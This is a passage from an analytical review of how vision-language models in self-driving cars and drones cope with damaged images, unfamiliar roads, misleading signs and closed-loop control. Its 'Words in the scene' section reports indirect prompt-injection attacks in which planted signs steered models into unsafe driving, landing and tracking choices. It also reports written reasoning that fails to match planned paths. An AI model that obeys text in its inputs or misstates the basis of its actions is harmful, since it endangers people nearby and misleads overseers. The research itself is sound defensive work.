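A confidence threshold that works on clear pictures of ordinary streets may fail when the sun is low or mud covers part of the lens. It may also fail when the road is full of vehicles that were rare in the training data, or when someone has put up a sign to mislead the model. The threshold still works then only if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

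Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoTrust*, treated tests of this kind as tests of trustworthiness, along with tests of privacy and fairness. They put about 18,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini, LLaVA-v1.6 and four models trained for driving, and the two general-purpose models scored higher overall. On snowy scenes, for example, LLaVA answered 80% of the questions correctly and DriveLM-Agent 42%. But the snow, fog and accident pictures came from different datasets with different questions, so the scores don't measure how much the weather itself reduced accuracy.

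All six models are now old, and later studies have largely replaced these results. DriveBench, by Xie and colleagues, compares clean and damaged versions of the same picture. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for newer models and also measures confidence. In that study, general-purpose models were no longer consistently ahead, and NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 came first on one dataset and last on another.

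### Glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

Mammen and colleagues tested five models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer, a size chosen with a vehicle's computing limits in mind. They made four damaged copies of every picture: one with a bright spot in a random place, one with patchy fog, one with horizontal motion blur, and one with two to four blurred ovals that imitated dirt on the lens. The damage is synthetic, so it has the same limits as the artificial weather described earlier.

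The effect of image damage depended heavily on the questions. On DrivingVQA, which takes its questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points under any kind of damage. A model can answer some theory questions from general driving knowledge, which may explain why the damage mattered so little, as in DriveBench. Mammen and colleagues didn't run the test without images, so they can't confirm this.

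The questions in NuScenes-QA-mini cover what objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. The damage mattered more here, and glare was the most harmful kind for three of the five models.

| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
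| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA 4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Fog lowered the scores of the first four models by less than three points each. DriveFusionQA, which its developers trained for driving questions, scored slightly higher on every kind of damaged picture than on clean ones. With 1,117 questions, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

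The last two columns give the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 15 points. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

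ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If all of Qwen3.5's calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 42.1 + 49.5 = 91.6% on clean pictures and 29.5 + 63.4 = 92.9% in glare. On that assumption, its confidence stayed about the same while its accuracy fell by almost 13 points. The same calculation gives Gemma4 an average confidence of about 93% in both conditions.

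A bright spot can hide the object in question, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. The steady confidence is harder to justify. Qwen3.5 gets seven in ten of the questions in glare wrong, yet its confidence averages 93%, so many of its answers would still pass a 90% confidence threshold.

An engineer could correct constant overconfidence by scaling down the model's reported confidence, but a correction based on clean images would be too small in glare. Scaling also can't help identify errors if the model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

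Mammen and colleagues therefore also measured how often an uncertainty score ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one. This score is separate from the confidence used for ECE and takes into account how much the image contributed to the answer. A result of 50% is no better than chance. On DrivingVQA, the results for all five models stayed between 49% and 57% in every condition. On NuScenes-QA-mini, LLaVA-OneVision's result fell from 65% on clean pictures to 52% in glare, so the score was almost useless in a condition where the model made more mistakes.

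The other two datasets are less useful for measuring the effect of image damage. STRIDE-QA requires a distance within 25% and a heading within 10 degrees, and no model got more than 20% right even on clean pictures, so damage could not lower their scores much. Motion blur even raised Gemma4's score from 13.1% to 16.7%. The fourth dataset, Open Spatial Reasoning, has only 50 questions, so a single answer changes the score by two percentage points.

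### A remedy that helps some models

Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which needs no retraining. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input affects the rest, to find and emphasise the relevant parts of the image.

With VEA, Alpamayo gained 7 to 8 points on DrivingVQA, with both clean and damaged pictures, and 3 to 9 points on NuScenes-QA-mini. VEA also recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5 had lost to glare. But LLaVA-OneVision did worse with VEA on NuScenes-QA-mini in every condition. Alpamayo also did worse with it on STRIDE-QA, where its score on clean pictures fell by 4.1 points from only 9.5%.

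The researchers attribute Alpamayo's loss to VEA adding no information about motion, which many STRIDE-QA questions need. That can't be the whole reason, because Qwen3.5 gained 5 to 9 points on the same dataset. Some of the gains on DrivingVQA may come from having more room to reason rather than from VEA itself, since the settings list a limit of 512 tokens per answer for the VEA run and 128 for ordinary runs.

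Higher accuracy didn't always bring better calibration. With VEA, Alpamayo answered more DrivingVQA questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose. VEA also takes time, usually less than a second but about three seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA.

### Planning a path from damaged pictures

Models that plan a path seem to cope better. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) damaged the camera and lidar data from 250 nuScenes scenes and compared the planned paths with the recorded ones. The average error of UniAD, a planner that doesn't use language, rose from 0.66 metres on clean data to between 0.81 and 1.18 metres on damaged data. The share of its paths that led to a collision rose from 0.13% to as much as 1.18%. For the researchers' version of DriveVLM, which uses language, the average error rose from 0.69 metres to at most 0.86, and the share of paths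 that led to a collision rose from 0.29% to at most 0.50%.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven planners are more robust to sensor damage, but they judge this largely by how much each model's performance drops, which favours models that already perform poorly on clean data. OpenEMMA, another language-driven planner, had a collision rate of 0.58% on clean data, slightly higher than UniAD's in fog.

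OpenEMMA's path error was also almost identical in darkness, snow, fog and blur, at 1.08 to 1.10 metres. The model receives a five-second record of the car's speed and the curvature of its path as well as the picture, so the error may have stayed steady because the model uses the picture very little.

The results with damaged text support this reading. The camera-only version of the researchers' own model had an error of 0.43 metres on clean data and at most 0.65 metres with damaged pictures. When they instead deleted words from its text input, the error rose to 1.92 metres and the collision rate rose from 0.18% to 1.10%.

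Adding lidar and radar to that model reduced its errors, but it was still weak in the dark. Its error rose from 0.39 to 0.57 metres in the darkness test, even though the researchers left the lidar data intact because lidar doesn't depend on daylight. In fog, with both camera and lidar data damaged, the error was only 0.41 metres. Evidently, a model with a second sensor won't necessarily rely on it when the camera fails.

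### Roads in Bangladesh

Most of the road benchmarks described so far use nuScenes, whose scenes come from Boston and Singapore. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh, where cars share the road with rickshaws, motorcycles and roadside markets, and people often cross wherever they can. For each picture, annotators recorded whether there was a major hazard, which of 12 categories it belonged to, how soon it might cause harm, how severe it was and what a careful driver should do.

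The researchers tested three small open models without extra training. In the prompt, they told the models that the scenes showed mixed traffic in Bangladesh and warned them not to invent lane markings or crossings. The last column below shows the score, calculated from the published counts, that a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B | MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Same answer every time |
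|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard category | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| Timing of the risk | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% |
| Severity | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% | – |
| High-severity cases found | 3 of 58 | 0 of 58 | 13 of 58 | – |

The models scored 88.0% to 89.2% when asked whether a picture contained a hazard. Always answering yes would score about the same, because 89% of the pictures contain one.

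All three models were worse at identifying the type of hazard than a program that always chose the category for rickshaws and easybikes (battery-powered three-wheelers). Qwen chose that category for 426 of the 500 pictures, although it was the right answer for only 205. In one example, the main danger was a pedestrian, but the models named a rickshaw that stood out more.

The timing scores are the worst and the least certain. Most of the hazards, such as a bus that could be hiding a pedestrian, were latent, meaning they might become dangerous later. MiniCPM classified every risk as either immediate or both immediate and latent, never as latent alone. But a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the correct answer is partly a matter of opinion. One of four student annotators labelled each picture, and two of the four then reviewed all the labels, including their own.

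Severity may matter more to a driver. InternVL had the best overall score but rated none of the high-severity hazards as high, mostly because it rated nearly everything medium. The models' advice was also general. At least one of a model's recommended actions matched the annotators' list in 67% to 73% of cases, but the matching action was often "slow down" or "prepare to brake". The models had trouble with specific precautions, such as watching the space behind a bus.

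These results don't prove that the models do worse in Bangladesh than elsewhere. Al Maruf and colleagues deliberately picked a wide variety of difficult scenes, and they didn't ask the same questions about roads in another country. They also had to run Qwen and InternVL in compressed form because of memory limits.

The results show that a good score in Boston and Singapore is weak evidence of how well a model will perform on such roads, because the streets tested there contain few of these hazards. Measuring the effect of geography would require testing the same models, with the same questions and labelling rules, on matched pictures from several countries. A company planning to sell in Bangladesh would need to run at least the Bangladeshi part of that test.

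Changing the language of the question can also reduce accuracy. Hua and colleagues translated multiple-choice driving questions, and DriveLM-Agent's accuracy fell from 68% in English to 23% in Hindi, about what guessing among four options would give. GPT-4o-mini scored 79% in English and 77% in Hindi. Hua and colleagues suggest that training a model for driving only in English may weaken its ability in other languages.

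### Words in the scene

A driving model has to read signs, such as a "road closed" board or one held by a construction worker, and change its plan accordingly. But it processes the words on a sign together with its designer's instructions, so it may follow text it should ignore. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* because the instruction comes from the material the model is examining, not from the person using it.

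In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested models by placing misleading signs in the camera's view, without touching the vehicle or its software. In the driving test, the sign pushed the model towards an unsafe action in traffic. In the landing test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking test, a drone looked for a police car, and the sign was on an ordinary car.

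The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for pictures that the researchers hadn't used when preparing the signs.

| | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
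| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the attacker's intended mistake even without a sign. In the driving test, the sign added only 18 points, which could be due to chance because each figure is uncertain by about 15 points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its failures. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, better reading alone could make a model more vulnerable.

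In the robot test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe.

The landing attack also worked in a closed-loop simulation. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. Simulated rain did not change GPT-4o's landing result on still pictures but lowered the success rate in tracking from 91% to 80%.

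The attack on GPT-4o worked no less well in the physical test than in simulation, even though light and viewing angle vary outside a simulator. But the physical vehicle was a small robot car in a hallway, and its task was simpler, such as deciding whether to continue or stop when another robot was in the way. The main driving test used real street photographs with the signs added digitally, and the drone pictures came entirely from simulators. The gap between simulation and reality is therefore still unknown for full-size cars and real drones. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these figures may not hold for current frontier models.

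### Defences

Burbano and colleagues tested no defences. They suggest filters that detect instructions in the image or in the model's output, and training that teaches models to resist them. They note that the simplest defence, hiding all text from the model, would also hide a road worker's sign. Accepting instructions only from authorised people would have the same drawback on a public street, because the road worker is unknown to the system. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation.

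Other studies have put misleading text in the prompt rather than on a sign in the scene. When Hua and colleagues added false statements to questions about Japanese road scenes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 72% to 40%. Instructions such as "please ignore the traffic light" lowered it only to 68%. Some of those instructions were vague, so the comparison doesn't show that instructions mislead models less than false claims do.

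Liao and colleagues tested a defence against malicious text in the prompt. It compares the model's outputs from the camera alone, from lidar alone and from all the sensors together, and briefly trains the model towards whichever output has the highest probability. The defence reduced the number of frames without a valid path from 2,916 to 32, out of 5,689. The training used 32 samples from the test itself, so the model may have adapted to that particular attack. Liao and colleagues didn't try the defence on signs in the scene.

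In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) reports that Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, doesn't consider misleading signs a problem for its products. Mobileye says it combines several AI models with separate safety rules, but the article gives no results from testing them against such signs. An independent check such as radar could still detect a pedestrian in front of a car when the car's VLM outputs an instruction to proceed, but it couldn't help a tracking drone identify which car belongs to the police.

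## Does a good test score predict safe driving or flight?

In most of the tests described so far, the model only answers questions. Controlling a car or drone is harder because small errors accumulate, each action changes what the model sees next, and reasoning takes time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, and its model steers it one degree too far to the right. The car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres every second and, if it is 1.8 metres wide, crosses the edge of the lane after 3.5 seconds. In an open-loop test on the same road, every new picture comes from the human driver's car, which stays in the middle of the lane, so the model can repeat the same error many times without the car ever getting near the edge.

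A car that drifts out of its lane also sees views that careful drivers rarely record, such as the road from halfway over a lane marking. A model that learned by imitating those drivers may do worse on these views, so its next error may be larger. But a model's actions can also give it a better view. For example, a drone can fly lower to read a number plate, so a model that fails on a distant photograph may still succeed in flight.

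A test that scores only the answers would give two models the same mark even if one took twice as long to respond. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 13.9 metres in each second the model takes to answer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and the car needs 13.8 metres to stop under hard braking. If the model takes one second, the car has 26.1 metres left and stops in time. If it takes two seconds, the car has only 12.2 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 17 kilometres an hour.

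### Alpamayo 2 Super in both kinds of test

NVIDIA has published open-loop and closed-loop results for Alpamayo 2 Super, its largest driving model. All the figures are the company's own.

In the open-loop test, the model's error was 0.911 metres on 1,434 challenging samples from recorded drives. The model proposes six paths for the next 6.4 seconds. For each path, the measure, minADE₆, takes the average distance between where the model's car would be and where the human driver's car was at the same moment. It counts only the lowest of the six averages.

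Choosing the best path afterwards makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the average errors of the six paths are 0.9, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 metres. The score is 0.9 metres, although a path picked at random would be about 5 metres off on average. The scoring program can pick the best path because it has a record of what the human driver did, but a car has to commit to a path before anyone knows which is best. Tests are scored this way because a driver at a junction could reasonably turn or go straight, and a single guess would often miss the recorded choice. But the result shows only that a good path was among the six, not that the model would have chosen it.

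Closeness to the human driver's path also doesn't measure safety. If the driver passed a parked van with 70 centimetres to spare, paths 90 centimetres to either side of the driver's would get the same score, even though the one closer to the van would hit it and the other might be safe.

The closed-loop test ran in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, on 913 scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. AlpaSim generates camera images, gets a path from the model, moves the car and generates new images from its new position. The model scored 1.50 ± 0.13, where higher is better. According to NVIDIA, the test exposed collisions, close encounters and departures from the road that open-loop tests miss. However, the company's announcement gives neither a unit for the score nor a count of the collisions, so a buyer can use the score to compare models on the same test but not to estimate how often the car would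 crash.

The results don't clearly show that the larger model drives better than a smaller one, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The smaller model scored 1.37 ± 0.10 in closed loop, a range that overlaps with the larger model's. Its open-loop error was 0.916 metres, only half a centimetre more than the larger model's.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images in several ways. They found that driving depended on the images to a different degree in open-loop tests, which use recorded drives, than in closed-loop tests, where the model is in control. A model that copes with damaged images on recorded drives may therefore not cope as well when it is in control.

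### Do models that answer well also drive well?

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) measures the rank correlation between models' scores on driving questions and their closed-loop driving performance. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.664 for questions about locating things in the picture, 0.596 for questions about combining them into a scene, and 0.418 for questions that require higher-level reasoning.

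Question scores are therefore useful, especially those for basic questions. A developer who has to reject half of a group of models could reasonably start with the ones that can't locate things. But even with a correlation of 0.664, a model that answers well could still drive badly. These correlations are also with overall closed-loop driving performance, so they don't show whether question scores predict collisions.

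Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found almost no relationship between how accurately models answered questions about a driving scene and how far their planned paths were from the human driver's. They asked 13 models which things in the scene affected the car, and what would have happened if, for example, a green light had been red. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1, whereas a strong link would have put it close to −1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Alpamayo 1.5 came fourth on path error but answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, though unreadable answers counted as wrong.

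With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result doesn't contradict *DriveHierarchy*. The path test was also open-loop, which makes it a poor substitute for driving. One of the 13 models, SimLingo, came second to last on the questions and ninth on path error. Yet Hu and colleagues' survey reports that it achieved a leading driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The contrast may be partly due to the images, since CARLA's streets are simulated and Chembu and colleagues' questions use real photographs. Still, a developer who screened models with those questions would have rejected one of the best performers on Bench2Drive.

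A high average score can also hide the most serious failures. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models each navigation task 100 times. On a text map with some squares unknown, GPT-5 succeeded 93% of the time, but some of its failures used diagonal moves that the instructions had forbidden. When the researchers described a building on fire, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of runs and directed the person towards important documents in 32%. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. These tasks were written puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about driving skill, but they show why testers should examine failures as well as count them.

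### Flying whole missions

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can complete a whole drone mission from one instruction, such as "Drop a package next to the tent." Its benchmark, MissionBench, has 120 missions in simulated cities, forests and other places. The main results cover 22 models on 30 of the missions, with three runs each.

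At each step, the model receives up to three recent pictures and a list of its past actions, then chooses either a direction and distance to move or an angle to turn. It usually has 20 steps, or 50 on a patrol, and must signal when it has finished.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, completed 34.8% of the missions, while people flying with a keyboard completed 84.4%. When people had to use the same step-by-step interface as the models, their success rate fell to 70.0%, so the interface accounts for part of the gap. Only three people were tested with the keyboard and two with the step-by-step interface.

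| | Missions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People, models' interface | People, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and report information | 17 | 48.0% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| Get a close view of something | 7 | 19.0% | 46.2% | 71.4% |
| Land, deliver or collect | 3 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Patrol a route | 3 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 88.9% |

Gemini did worst on missions that ended with a physical action, such as delivering a package to a tent. On average it covered 86% of the distance to the target, but it completed none of the three missions. With so few missions, its true success rate is uncertain.

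Navaratnarajah and colleagues classified the failures of two other models. GPT-5.4 most often drifted or circled until it ran out of steps, which accounted for 36.6% of its failures but only 6.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini more often reached the right area but misidentified the object or didn't finish the task (28.9%), or ended in the wrong position (24.4%). It also declared success too early twice as often as GPT-5.4. A test on single pictures would not reveal the circling or the early stopping.

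In one study, models marked the target in the opening picture from each of ten missions and estimated its distance. More accurate marking correlated with more progress towards the target in flight (0.463), and larger distance errors correlated with less progress (−0.315). Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest distance error, 10.7 metres compared with 27.7 metres for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but completed only 3.3% of missions. A drone can correct a bad first estimate as it gets closer, which may be why the estimate matters so little.

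The correlation for marking may be too low, however, because the test may have misread Gemini 2.5 Pro's coordinates. That model scored almost zero for its boxes but still completed more missions than most of the models. SpatialSky-Bench seems to have the same problem with coordinates.

MissionBench may be too strict in one respect and is too lenient in two. To pass an inspection, the drone has to finish within 5 metres and 15 degrees of the human pilot's final position, so a drone that gets a good view from elsewhere can fail. A collision doesn't end the mission, although a single one might destroy a real drone. Gemini 3.1 Pro collided on 4.3% of its steps. The drone also completes each movement before the model chooses the next, so a slow model isn't penalised for its delay.

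### A Toyota Corolla among the cones

The Corolla trial included that delay, because the car could keep moving while the model was processing. Ramabadran and colleagues laid out a 127-metre course with a left turn and two right turns. Each model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. The software rejected any speed above 3.5 metres per second (12.6 kilometres an hour), and the car braked when a command ran out. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and ended all ten failed attempts by pressing it.

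Each model had up to three attempts, all in a single chat so that it could learn from its failures. The table shows how far along the course each attempt got and the typical time from a model's previous request or command to its next movement command. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time at 50 kilometres an hour.

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
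|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s | 68 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s | 308 m |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s | 174 m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s | 75 m |

Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to reach the finish zone, and the researchers estimate that a person would need far less than a minute. It succeeded partly by allowing for its own delay. After the first attempt, it reported that the car had travelled several metres while it was interpreting pictures. On the second, it requested speeds of only 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. At 0.8 metres per second, the car travels four metres during a five-second delay. Driving this slowly works in an empty car park, but a car in traffic can't slow to walking pace whenever its model needs time to interpret images.

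Grok had more trouble with its delay. On its second attempt, its last command was based on a picture taken 17 seconds earlier, and the car had rolled 7.4 metres since then. Responding quickly wasn't enough, though, as Sol was almost as quick as Astra and never got past the first corner. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at that corner, mainly because the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Sol wrongly assumed that a cone's colour showed which side it marked.

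These results are a weak basis for ranking the models. Each model had only one independent trial, because its later attempts built on its earlier ones. Each also ran in different agent software, which may have affected speed and results. The car made the task harder, because its turning radius was about 16 metres at full steering, and on one attempt it reached 2.8 metres per second when Sol's command was for 1. The researchers' instructions also listed about 60 seconds for a 90-degree turn at 1 metre per second, which would really have taken about 25.

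The scores also depend on how far a car may stray from the centre line. The researchers allowed 4 metres. With a 3-metre limit, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. Astra's completed run is more convincing because it ended with the car parked in the right place. The result doesn't apply to systems built for driving, such as Waymo's. Walford (2026) draws the same contrast in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo*.

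### Does the written explanation match what caused the action?

The reasons that Alpamayo and similar models write can help engineers trace a failure only if they are related to the path the model plans. An earlier study found that removing the written reasoning made little difference to planning scores. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the content of the reasoning instead of removing it.

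They took four driving models, let each one write its reason, and then edited the text before the model produced its path. The pictures stayed the same. One edit reversed the decision, for example by changing "nudge right" to "nudge left". Another deleted the text. Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted that shift:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

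For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures below are average distances between the old and new paths, in metres.

| | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Reversing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than rewording it. Removing AutoVLA's text shifted its path more than making the text wrong did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the text's meaning, but its largest shift was only 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras. Deleting its text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the model doesn't normally rely on the text to plan its path, although a false sentence can still shift the path.

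Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so this result doesn't conflict with an average shift of 0.64 metres over many scenes.

A small effect from editing the text isn't necessarily a fault. If the cameras show a truck on the left and the text is changed to "go left", a safe car should ignore the text. The text could also explain the path accurately without affecting it, if the model bases both on the same things in the picture. In that case, changing the scene should change both the text and the path.

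Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had cited as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They did this for 425 combinations of model and object, covering AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often the path and explanation disagreed.

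They also compared the direction each model stated with the direction of its planned path, without any edits. AutoVLA's path ended on the side the model had named in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than a coin toss.

This comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. It checks only whether the path ends to the left or right of where the car started. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still end up further left. The published examples of Alpamayo's statements describe small nudges like this. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns, and those are easy to classify. A fairer test would measure movement relative to the lane. The study also didn't include Alpamayo 2 Super, whose explanations may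 be better or worse.

General-purpose models can also state a plan and then fail to follow it. After two failures in the Corolla trial, Grok wrote that it would send each command before the previous one ran out. But on its third attempt, every command arrived after the previous one had expired and the car had stopped. Sol wrote, correctly, that the cones' colours didn't matter, and that it would follow the line of cones on its left. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and crossed the cones in the same place as before.

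## Can other sensors, software or people catch the errors?

If a VLM overlooks a pedestrian, the mistake can kill her unless another part of the system, such as radar, detects her in time for the car to brake. Whether to trust the model therefore depends on the whole system, including its sensors, the software around the model and the people supervising it.

Suppose a VLM misses a van parked half in the lane and proposes a path straight through it. Lidar detects a solid object 25 metres ahead, and a program called a path checker rejects the path because it would hit that object. The car then carries out a fallback, such as braking to a stop. Some systems also have a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera images look unlike those the system was built for. Each safeguard catches some errors and misses others.

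| Safeguard | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar or radar | Overlooked obstacles, wrong distances | A police officer's "stop" misread as "go" |
| Path checker | A path that runs into a detected object | Needless braking, and any rule it doesn't contain |
| Monitor for unusual inputs | Unfamiliar scenes, damaged images | Confident mistakes in ordinary scenes |
| Fallback (stop, hover, land) | Nothing by itself, but limits harm after an alarm | Any error that raises no alarm |
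| Attentive person | Misread gestures and signs | Errors that leave no time to react |

### Measuring the distance and checking the path

Lidar calculates distance as the speed of light × a laser pulse's return time / 2. A pulse reflected from 40 metres away returns after about 267 billionths of a second, whether it hits a van, a child or an object the VLM can't name. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. But lidar records a police officer 12 metres ahead as a person-shaped group of points, which doesn't include the meaning of his hand signal.

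A simple path checker needs only a few numbers:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 50 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres to stop. If the VLM places the van at 40 metres and lidar places it at 25, the car has 4.3 metres to spare by the lidar reading. It will cover that distance in about a third of a second, which is all the time the checker has to act.

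Mobileye's researchers set out a fuller version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS defines safe distances from other road users and makes the car brake when it gets too close. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a checker with five rules, which cover obstacles on the path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. The obstacle rule relaxes when the planned path clearly goes around the object, because otherwise the car might never get past it.

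These checks work on distances and speeds. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that they aren't designed to detect errors of meaning, such as a misunderstood direction or an invented object. A checker that can only slow the car also can't correct a VLM that brakes for something imaginary, and unnecessary braking is dangerous on a motorway.

The checker must also have the authority to act. In one simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), the RSS checker requested braking, but the system chose the original plan because that plan had a higher score. The car braked later and still crashed. A test of detection alone would have counted this as a success, because the checker had detected the conflict.

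### How two safeguards can fail together

Suppose a VLM and a lidar detector each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or 1 in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each one's misses have a shared cause that defeats both:

joint miss rate = shared misses + (separate misses of the VLM × separate misses of the lidar)

The joint miss rate is then 0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.0001008, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the rate for independent misses, and almost all of it comes from misses with a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failures. Even if only one miss in a thousand had a shared cause, the joint rate would be about double the independent rate.

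Mobileye's safety argument for RSS relied on sensor errors being approximately independent. Mobileye argued that radar works well in bad weather but metal objects can cause it to make errors, while cameras generally handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it and lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. Although these errors differ, a system that dismisses lidar returns as fog may also dismiss a real pedestrian.

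Faults inside the vehicle can be harder to notice than fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Calibration faults shift the positions the system assigns to objects, even though each sensor still appears to work normally.

Separate neural networks can also share errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found that networks' errors could not be assumed to be independent even when the networks used different data sources, although its results don't directly cover the combination of camera, lidar and radar. A path checker may share even more with the model it checks. *AlpaSafe* (2026) uses a small network to score each proposed path for the risk of a collision or of leaving the road, but that network works from the driving model's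 own internal numbers, so it probably can't detect a pedestrian who isn't represented in them.

A model with an extra sensor is still a single channel. The planner that Liao and colleagues tested got worse in the dark even though its lidar data was intact. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) instead argues for two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to keep the vehicle safe alone. This protects better against a muddy lens, but it costs more and needs a rule for when the channels disagree. It also leaves only the camera channel to interpret the police officer's gesture.

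### Detecting that something is wrong

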